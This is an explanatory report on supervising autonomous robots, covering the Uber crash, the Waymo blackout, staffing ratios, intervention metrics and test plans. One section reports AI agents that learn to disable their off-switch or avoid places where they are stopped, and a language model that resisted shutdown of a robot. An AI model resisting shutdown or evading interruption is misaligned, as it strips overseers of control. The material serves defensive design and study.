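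| 1.2 s | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Loses control to the operator | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. The software had measured her position for more than five seconds, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It also was not designed to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators routinely encountered such pedestrians.

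The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the investigators found no sign of fatigue or intoxication. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as a contributing cause.

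Choosing to stream a show at work is harder to excuse than letting one's mind wander, but Uber had reason to know that its operators might not keep watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule, even though it rarely reviewed cabin videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's videos.

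Uber had also removed or weakened several safeguards that did not depend on her attention.

- **Automatic braking.** The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.
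- **Braking without delay.** To prevent needless hard braking, Uber's software did nothing for one second after it detected an emergency, and did not alert the operator during that second. If it could no longer avoid the crash after that, it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften the impact.
- **The second operator.** Until autumn 2017, a colleague in the passenger seat made notes about the car's behaviour. Uber gave that task to the driver, using a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator then had to look away from the road to make notes.

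Each of these decisions made Uber more dependent on one person's attention. The company treated her as the main protection in an emergency, but the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

Uber later kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second delay and put two people back in each car. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a cabin camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to her supervisor. The company limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. At the time of the NTSB's report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h, which gave little evidence of how well operators would stay attentive elsewhere.

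### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Shorter periods of watching have the most direct support. In Mackworth's experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest performed nearly as well as they had at the start. Uber's two hours look far too long by that standard. Helton and Russell found in 2015 that rest restored detection better than a switch to another task, so half an hour of answering email may help less than half an hour of rest. Rotation also costs money and adds handovers, when the next supervisor has to learn what every robot is doing.

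Active tasks can help if they keep the supervisor involved with the robot. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants took over the gauge monitoring from the software for ten minutes in the middle of a long session and caught more of its failures afterwards. Uber's note-taking was also an active task, but it drew the operator's eyes away from the road. A hospital could ask the supervisor to predict which way the robot will turn, or to correct labels on the live picture. Nobody seems to have tested whether these two tasks prevent accidents.

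Attention monitoring can detect and correct visible inattention. In the test-track study, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter still crashed. A gaze camera would have detected the Uber operator's phone use within seconds, which alone may justify having one. But the camera can't show whether a supervisor who is looking at a patient on the screen has realised that the robot hasn't recognised the patient.

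The evidence on manual practice comes mostly from aviation. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in 2016 and found that recent practice mattered more for precise hand-flying than total experience. Casner's results suggest that practice should include diagnosis and decisions as well as steering. For a robot supervisor, this could mean taking over from a frozen video feed, working out which way the camera is pointing and deciding whether the arm can safely move. Ten minutes a week in a simulator would be a small commitment, but how much practice robot supervisors need is unknown.

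Simulated faults give supervisors more to detect when real ones are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images for this reason. In a 2008 study with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced automation failures in training checked the automation's advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

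A hospital could test a supervisor by playing short recordings of hazards on her console and, as soon as she responds, telling her that the hazard was a recording. She must never have a reason to wait and see whether a hazard is real, so her stop command should stop the real robot even during a test, and the hospital should run tests only where a needless stop is harmless.

Combining short rotations with simulated faults seems to be the best use of a hospital's resources. Gaze monitoring is a useful addition but a poor substitute for either. None of these measures would have replaced the automatic braking that Uber switched off.

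### How many robots one person can handle on average

Even an attentive supervisor can help only a limited number of robots. In the early 2000s, the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can keep working. It is based on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working again.

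Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works by itself for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. While the first robot works alone, the supervisor can help ten others for a minute each and return to the first just as it needs help again.

This result is an upper limit because it leaves her no spare time. It also omits the time she needs to understand each robot's situation. If that takes half a minute, the interaction time rises to 1.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 7.7, so she can handle seven robots rather than eleven.

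Several robots can also need attention at once. The table assumes that neglect and interaction times vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) around the same averages of 10 minutes and 1 minute. It also includes the case where every robot calls at once and each needs exactly one minute.

| Robots | Share of time she is busy | Average wait if calls are independent | Wait for the last robot if all call at once |
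|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 19 s | 3 min |
| 6 | 52% | 38 s | 5 min |
| 11 | 84% | 2 min 9 s | 10 min |

If eleven robots call for help at once and the supervisor spends a minute on each, the last one waits ten minutes. A delivery robot parked against a wall can safely wait that long, but the delay could be disastrous if the robot is blocking a fire door.

A broken lift, a fire alarm or a faulty software update can make all eleven robots need help at once. Each robot needs help for one minute in eleven on average, so if their needs were independent, the chance of all eleven needing help at a given moment would be 1 in 11¹¹, or about one in 285 billion. Because a single event can affect all the robots, the real chance is roughly the chance of that event. A hospital that has measured its robots on ordinary days for a year may have no data on such events.

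Fan-out is also calculated only from the time a supervisor spends helping robots, so it does not apply to a supervisor who is supposed to spot hazards that the robots miss. Suppose she looks at eleven camera pictures in turn for two seconds each, so that she sees each robot once every 22 seconds. If a robot heads for the gap between a bed and an infusion stand and reaches it six seconds after the first sign, she would notice in time to stop it in only about one case in four. For such hazards, the hospital needs one supervisor for every one or two robots, or an operating boundary that removes the hazard.

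### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. The outage led many cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to request help at once. The cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

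According to a filing by Waymo (2026) with the California regulator, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number and answers slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

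By then the delays were already affecting emergency services. At 5.46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). In its account of a later hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires.

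Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours. It says the cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops, and that ordinary traffic caused some of them. SFCTA writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were there, so it probably confused stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

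The same surge also affected the emergency hotline. Dispatchers called it 31 times, according to the head of the city's emergency management department, quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A hospital should keep a separate line for nurses who need a robot moved, with someone whose only job is to answer it.

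The cars requested confirmation under a cautious rule that Waymo had adopted in its early deployment, and Waymo says the rule worked well in smaller outages. Ten cars asking at every doubtful junction make only a few calls, but hundreds can overwhelm the staff when every junction is doubtful at once. A single car can also wait safely for an answer, whereas hundreds of waiting cars can block the roads that emergency vehicles need.

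Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a whole region as having a blackout, so they answer the question once for all the cars. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert. SFCTA also mentions a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first. A hospital could copy all of this. When the fire alarm sounds, one command should send every robot to a safe position, and the supervisor's list should start with the robots in doorways.

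More staff would also help. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues for mandatory backup remote operations in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But staff can't help cars they can't reach, and the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The same event can therefore leave more cars needing help and prevent staff from providing it. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, calls for emergency planning that covers lost communications as well as overwhelmed remote assistants.

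Fixing one shared cause does not remove the others. On 4 July 2026, idling Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). The mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, the company paused its service in the city again after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

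### What companies disclose about staffing

Companies publish few staffing ratios. At the hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to SFCTA. The month before, Waymo had told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly one for every 43 cars. This worldwide average doesn't show how many assistants were free to help cars in San Francisco on the evening of the power cut.

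Other robotaxi staffing ratios vary widely. In 2023, Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. At 4%, the fan-out formula would allow 25 cars per person, so Cruise had some spare capacity on an ordinary day. The Chinese company Pony.ai aimed for one assistant per 30 cars by the end of 2025. China's transport ministry, in its 2023 guidelines, called for at least one remote safety operator for every three fully driverless taxis.

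These numbers apply to different jobs. Waymo's assistants respond to requests from cars that drive themselves, and they aren't expected to watch 43 video streams for hazards. A hospital that relies on a supervisor to notice a patient on the floor can't use Waymo's ratio to justify giving her 43 robots.

Makers of delivery and humanoid robots disclose even less. Starship Technologies has said that its pavement delivery robots drive themselves 99% of the time. By the formula, one person could supervise 100 of them, but the percentage doesn't show whether the robots need help at different times or all at once, such as after heavy snow. 1X offers remote operators to do chores that its home humanoid, NEO, cannot yet do alone. Each of these chores occupies one operator per robot until it is finished.

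A hospital buying robots learns more from how long they wait for help than from the ratio of robots to supervisors. It should ask how many supervisors are on duty at the quietest hour of the night, and how long the last robot waited on the most recent occasion when all of them called for help at once. If that has never happened, the hospital can test it by pausing every robot at once while the corridors are quiet and timing how long the staff take to get the last one moving.

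## Keeping a learning robot from working against intervention

Even an attentive supervisor can lose influence over a robot that learns from experience. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train robots, the software tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to score higher. If the score counts deliveries, stopping the robot lowers the score. Training then favours whatever leads to fewer stops, including behaviour that makes the robot harder to stop, even if the robot has no survival instinct.

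### How stops change the learned route

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching a box from outside, which its owner considers more important. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Because going outside earns only 0.5 points on average, the robot learns to stay indoors.

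*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated warehouse in which a robot can disable the mechanism that stops it. The robot moves one square at a time, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching its goal. The short route leads through a corridor where, in half of the runs, the simulation freezes the robot to protect other workers. A frozen robot keeps losing points until the run ends at 100 steps. A longer route passes a button that switches the freezing off. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this grid, gives the short route as 8 steps and the detour as 12. The robot therefore averages −29 points on the short route and 38 when it takes the detour and disables the stop.

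| Share of runs in which the robot would be stopped | Short route | Detour past the button |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 38 |
| 3% | 37.7 | 38 |
| 50% | −29 | 38 |

The detour becomes worthwhile when as few as 3% of runs are stopped. A milder penalty doesn't solve the problem either. If a stopped run scored 0 instead of −100, the short route would still average only 21 points with half its runs stopped.

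A hospital robot usually can't reach its own off-switch, but it can choose its route. If nurses stop it most often in front of their station, and its maker retrains it on those trips, it may learn to use the back corridor, where there are fewer people to stop it or notice a patient on the floor.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change of policy. While the stop lasts, a fixed policy such as "brake and stand still" chooses the actions in place of the learned one. They write the combined policy as:

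INT(π) = θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π

Here π is the learned policy and π_INT is the fixed one. I is the probability, given the history so far, that the situation calls for an interruption, for example because somebody has pressed the button. θ is the probability that the robot then obeys. A learning method is safely interruptible if, whatever the pattern of interruptions during training, the learned policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody will interrupt again. A robot trained with such a method has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

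Whether a method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two classic methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both add the immediate reward to the value of what comes next, but they differ in what they count as coming next:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action the robot actually takes

(γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The example below ignores it.)

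Suppose the hospital robot is at the entrance to the main corridor, where driving on is worth 10 points and turning back is worth 2. A supervisor makes it turn back half the time. Q-learning still estimates the corridor's value at 10, because it uses the best next action, which is driving on. Sarsa's estimate is 6, the average of 10 and 2. If the back corridor is worth 8, a robot trained with Q-learning keeps using the main corridor, while one trained with Sarsa switches to the back. Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to Sarsa to fix this, so that after an interruption the software updates its estimate with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

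Both methods require a record of which actions a person forced. In the simulated warehouse, the robot chooses "forward" but stays where it is when a person intervenes. Without that record, Q-learning would treat the failure to move as a property of the corridor and learn to avoid the corridor.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) found that some common algorithms ignore overridden actions completely, while others try to varying degrees to avoid overrides that reduce their reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified action tries to disable the off-switch. A buyer should therefore ask which algorithm the maker uses and what data it learns from.

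### What the proof assumes

The result for Q-learning holds only in the long run, and only if the robot faces a finite number of situations, can reach each one from any other, and keeps trying every action in each. A ward does not meet these conditions. For example, a robot that has injured a patient cannot return to the situation before the injury.

The robot must also sometimes ignore the button during training. If a supervisor always stopped it before the fire door, it would never learn the value of driving through. Orseau and Armstrong let θ, the probability that the robot obeys an interruption, rise towards 1 as training proceeds, for example as 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the robot would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. That is unacceptable for an emergency stop, so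 this part of the training should be done in a simulator.

Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, including policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and are popular in robotics. Leike and colleagues write that policy gradient, one such method, is not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes makes it so.

In a hospital, the most important assumption is probably that the designers have chosen the right score. If nurses keep stopping the robot because it passes people too closely, the score is wrong, but a safely interruptible robot will not learn this from the stops. A person has to correct the score, which is slower but lets someone check the change before it affects patients.

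### The off-switch game

Another approach does let the robot learn from being stopped, by treating the stop as evidence of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

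Suppose the hospital robot finds a crumpled napkin on a bedside shelf and considers throwing it away. With probability 0.8 the napkin is rubbish, and removing it is worth +10. With probability 0.2 the patient has wrapped her dentures in it, and removing it is worth −30. The average results are:

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a person who judges correctly: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

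Deferring is the best choice because the person lets the robot continue only when the action is good. If she stops it, she has prevented a loss, so a robot that works for her benefit gains from being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected loss avoided in the bad ones (0.2 × 30 = 6). Here it is 6, the difference between the expected value of deferring (8) and that of the next best option (2).

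People make mistakes, however. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, whatever is in the napkin, deferring yields:

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

Deferring to the supervisor yields more than 2 only while e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. The result also depends on which mistakes she makes. If automation bias leads her to approve everything, she is right about all the rubbish and wrong about all the dentures. Deferring to her then yields 8 − 6 = 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot has no reason to ask.

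### Overconfident robots and mistaken people

The robot's incentive to wait also depends on the probability it assigns to the napkin being rubbish. The table varies only this probability and keeps the same gain and loss.

| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 14% |
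| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Suppose the robot is 99% sure when it should be 80% sure, and the nurse errs 5% of the time. The robot will calculate that it should not wait for her, but acting is actually worth 2 and deferring to her is worth 7.3. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

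They also consider people whose judgement the robot has good reason to distrust. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. That seems sensible for the car, but the same reasoning would let a hospital robot discount a confused patient's stop command, even though the hospital has given her stop command priority over every command to move.

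Misheard answers have the same effect as mistaken ones. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. It believes the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to the owner, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Because the advantage is so small, asking becomes the worse choice if the chance of confusing "yes" and "no" is even a little more than 1%. Neth also points out that some decision rules, such as those that give extra weight to the worst case, can make an agent avoid information because it might be misleading.

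The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that deferring can then be the wrong choice even if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits.

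| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0. If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since running old code can lose only 1 point. If the assistant could tell her everything it knows, it could leave every decision to her without lowering their average score. However, Garber and colleagues found cases in which a better-informed human or a limited exchange of messages makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less.

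Their model, like the original game, has no penalty for asking, but on a ward asking takes time. If each question about the napkin lost the robot 3 points and the nurse was wrong a quarter of the time, deferring would yield 1.5 points, and the robot would do better to act without asking.

A more basic concern is that today's robots may not maximise expected utility. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to doing so. The game is still useful as advice to designers, who should give a robot accurate estimates of its own uncertainty, but it is no reason to expect a robot on sale today to wait for a nurse.

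### Written rules for robots that use language models

A robot that takes instructions in words can also take rules in words, such as "stop when a person tells you to". In 2025, Sermanet and colleagues produced lists of such rules, called robot constitutions, largely by machine. They used an AI model to generate a dangerous addition to a photograph of an ordinary room, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator to add it. The model then generated good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. The researchers assembled these rules into constitutions and had software amend them, which raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitutions performed better than both human-written ones and no constitution.

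Most of the test questions describe a situation and ask whether an instruction is undesirable. In one, a recycling robot is told to ignore a curious child and crush the rubbish with its gripper. In another, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model objected, cited the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

A good score on such questions is evidence that the model can recognise a bad order. The test scores only the model's judgement, so it doesn't show what the robot does when someone stops it halfway through a task. The researchers also demonstrated a robot rejecting actions that broke its constitution, but refusing a bad order is a different ability from accepting a stop.

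The two abilities could conflict. Suppose someone tells the robot chef to stop while the stove is on. If the software checks this command against the constitution, the rule about fire hazards counts against obeying it. A stop command should never have to pass that check. The stove is a real hazard, but it should be handled by an exit that people have approved in advance.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown of the robot it controlled. When its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the model resisted less often, though it still did so occasionally in simulation.

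Researchers disagree about the reason for such behaviour. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) examines earlier tests of this kind, which involved only software, and attributes the resistance to ambiguous instructions and conflicting goals. Clearer wording removed the resistance in their experiments, although they don't claim it would work everywhere. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing theory and tests fall well short of showing that AI systems would resist shutdown when a global catastrophe was at stake.

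A hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a robot that keeps moving because "finish the round by six" seemed to outrank "stop" is as dangerous to the patient as one protecting itself. Staff on a busy ward also give ambiguous instructions all day.

### Stops the policy cannot influence, and records that mark them

The stop must therefore work whatever the learned policy does. The separate safety controller and circuits described earlier meet this requirement as long as the policy cannot affect them. The arm should not be able to reach the robot's stop button, and the AI model should have no access to the stop settings, the supervisor's console or the log.

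An independent stop prevents the robot from resisting, but the robot can still learn to avoid the places where people stop it. Preventing that requires training records that mark every intervention. Each record should contain the action the policy chose, the action the robot carried out, who or what caused the difference, when it began and ended, and the reason if anyone gave one. The maker can then treat different interventions differently, for example like this:

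| Intervention | What the robot may learn if the record doesn't mark it | How to use it in training |
|---|---|---|
| A person stops or pauses the robot | To avoid that corridor or, if it learns by imitation, to stand still there | Don't count the lost time or the missed delivery against the route |
| A person guides the arm | That its own policy opened the drawer | Use it as a demonstration, once somebody has checked that it was a good one |
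| The safety system makes a protective stop | To pass people where the scanner doesn't detect them | Penalise closeness to people, measured with a different sensor, and not the stop itself |

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips from the training data is also likely to bias the robot. Suppose the supervisor pauses 10 trips out of 100 because visitors are blocking the corridor. The corridor is empty in the other 90, so a robot trained only on those trips would not learn that visitors can block it.

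*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes an alternative in which the learning software continues the task in a simulation when a person interrupts the robot, so it still learns the reward the trip would have earned. The method has worked in simple grid worlds. On a ward, it would need a simulation that reliably predicts what patients and visitors do next, and no such simulation exists.

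Until these methods have a track record on real robots, it is probably safest to switch off learning on the ward. The maker can retrain the robot elsewhere on the marked records, and the hospital can compare the old and new versions before installing an update. If the new version takes the back corridor more often, someone should find out why before it is put into service.

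## Testing the supervision and deciding whether to allow more autonomy

A hospital that tests its robot's brakes, radio link and supervisor separately can miss problems in how they work together. For example, a patient could be hurt because an alert opened behind another window on the supervisor's console. The hospital therefore also needs to test the whole response, from a hazard appearing in the corridor to the robot reaching a safe position, with a typical supervisor on a normal shift. The results help the hospital decide whether the robot can operate safely with less supervision.

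### A test plan for the whole chain

| Test | What the hospital does | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a random moment | Presses the stop button or withdraws permission during a delivery | Time and distance to standstill, position of the arm and load | The robot ends up anywhere other than in the position people approved |
| Sensor fault | Covers a camera, freezes its picture or shifts the laser readings by 20 cm | Time until the robot slows down and reports the fault | The robot drives on, or the console shows the frozen picture as live |
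| Network fault | Cuts the link, delays it by a second, then restores it | Time until the fallback action begins | The robot carries out an old command when the link returns |
| Unannounced drill | Puts a dummy under a grey blanket on the floor of a closed corridor | Share of dummies the supervisor notices, and the time left when her command arrives | Somebody or something else has to stop the robot |
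| Simultaneous requests | Makes every robot ask for help at once, at the quietest hour of the night | Wait for the most urgent robot and for the last one | A robot in a fire door waits behind one parked at a wall |

Random timing matters because engineers tend to test at convenient moments. But if the arm is above the bed for 4 seconds of a 5-minute delivery, only one random stop in 75 will, on average, fall in those seconds. It is better to pick a random moment within each phase and compare the result with the approved exit for that phase. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording what authority the robot had throughout the action, which would show whether it kept working after someone withdrew permission.

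During the drills, an attendant should walk beside the robot with a hand near the stop button. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for remotely driven cars and counts a disengagement whenever a safety driver in the car overrides the remote driver with the pedals or steering wheel. In the hospital, each time the attendant has to act before the remote supervisor, the event is logged as a failure of remote supervision. She should also accompany some ordinary trips so that her presence doesn't reveal which trips are drills.

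A few drills are weak evidence that a supervisor notices hazards reliably. A supervisor who misses one hazard in seven still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 drills in a row. It takes about 60 drills without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that she misses no more than one in 20.

California's new rules for driverless cars offer a comparison for the simultaneous test. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies have two minutes after an official message to direct their fleets to leave an emergency zone. That limit covers only the order to leave, so a hospital rehearsing a fire alarm should also time how long the last robot takes to clear the doors.

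### Why the intervention rate misleads

The intervention rate is the number of human interventions per hour of robot operation. It is easy to measure, but a falling rate doesn't always mean the robot has improved. The rate also falls if supervisors stop looking, or if a manager tells them to stop interfering. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 hours of deliveries.

| Situation | Hazards that needed a person | Caught | Missed | Needless stops | Interventions per 100 hours |
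|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 36 | 4 | 24 | 6.0 |
| The robot improves | 10 | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| The supervisor looks less often | 40 | 12 | 28 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A manager discourages interventions | 40 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 1.5 |

The rate drops by three-quarters in all three cases, but in two of them the patients are in much more danger than before. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) makes the same point about test drivers, who may intervene less as they come to trust a car, even if the car hasn't changed. The rate can also rise for a good reason, such as the hospital hiring a more attentive supervisor.

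### California's disengagement reports

California has the longest public record of "disengagements", when a self-driving car being tested leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. The state required companies to report them from 2014. The last reports under the old rules covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

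State documents disagree on what companies had to count as a disengagement. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) limits the term to detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The difference could be large, because most takeovers may be precautionary. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites research in which test drivers started 80% of disengagements because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or they didn't trust the car enough.

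*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) identifies four ways in which compliance data fail to support a safety claim, and each has an equivalent on the ward. The event may not measure the ability in question, as when interventions are counted in place of injuries. The exposure may differ, because a robot has fewer chances to hurt someone in 100 hours in an empty storeroom than in 100 hours beside beds. The conditions may differ, as between a day shift and a night shift. Finally, whoever collects the data decides what to log, and a maker whose contract rewards a low intervention rate may have a reason to log fewer interventions.

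In April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports, which its DMV said "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures that made a test driver take over and cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a person to move them. During testing, they also report hard braking. The DMV acknowledges that stakeholders lobbied for the system-failure measure, partly to avoid burdensome reporting.

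The new count removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove useful warnings, because it covers only malfunctions that prevent the software from driving reliably. If a test driver brakes because the car has confidently misread a scene, the company may well decide that nothing malfunctioned. A hospital that counted this way would leave out every case in which a supervisor stopped a robot from harming a patient it had mistaken for an object. Hospitals should log every intervention and sort them afterwards.

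### Measures to use alongside the rate

| Measure | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Missed hazards | Drills, and reviewers who watch randomly chosen recordings |
| Late interventions | Compare the time of each command with the last moment at which it could have worked |
| Needless stops | Work out what would have happened without the stop |
| Near misses | Reports from staff and patients, and protective stops very close to a person |

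Missed hazards are the hardest to count because they go unrecorded, but comparing the lists of two independent observers gives an estimate. Suppose the supervisor caught 30 hazards during some recorded shifts, a reviewer who hasn't seen her log finds 40, and 24 appear on both lists. She caught 24 of the reviewer's 40, or 60%. If she caught the same share of all hazards, there were about 50. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so both people missed about 4. They probably missed more than that, because a hazard that is hard to see on camera is hard for both of them to spot.

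Average reaction times can make late interventions look rarer than they are. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found in California's reports from 2015 to 2017 that test drivers needed about 0.83 to 0.87 seconds on average to take control. That is faster than the average motorist brakes, but the time was measured from the car's alert, so it leaves out any hazard the car failed to detect. The review also mentions disengagements that companies caused in planned fault tests. A hospital should mark its own drills in the log so that weeks with more testing don't look more dangerous.

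Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator had not taken over, to separate needed from needless interventions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists the cases that would have ended in contact. A hospital could replay its logs in a similar way, though the result would depend on assumptions about what the patient would have done next. If the replay is inconclusive, counting the intervention as needed is safer.

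Near-miss thresholds have to suit the machine. California counts a braking event if the car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more. A delivery robot that drives at 1.0 metre per second could never lose that much speed, so none of its stops would count. It would be more useful to count protective stops that leave less than 20 centimetres between the robot and a person.

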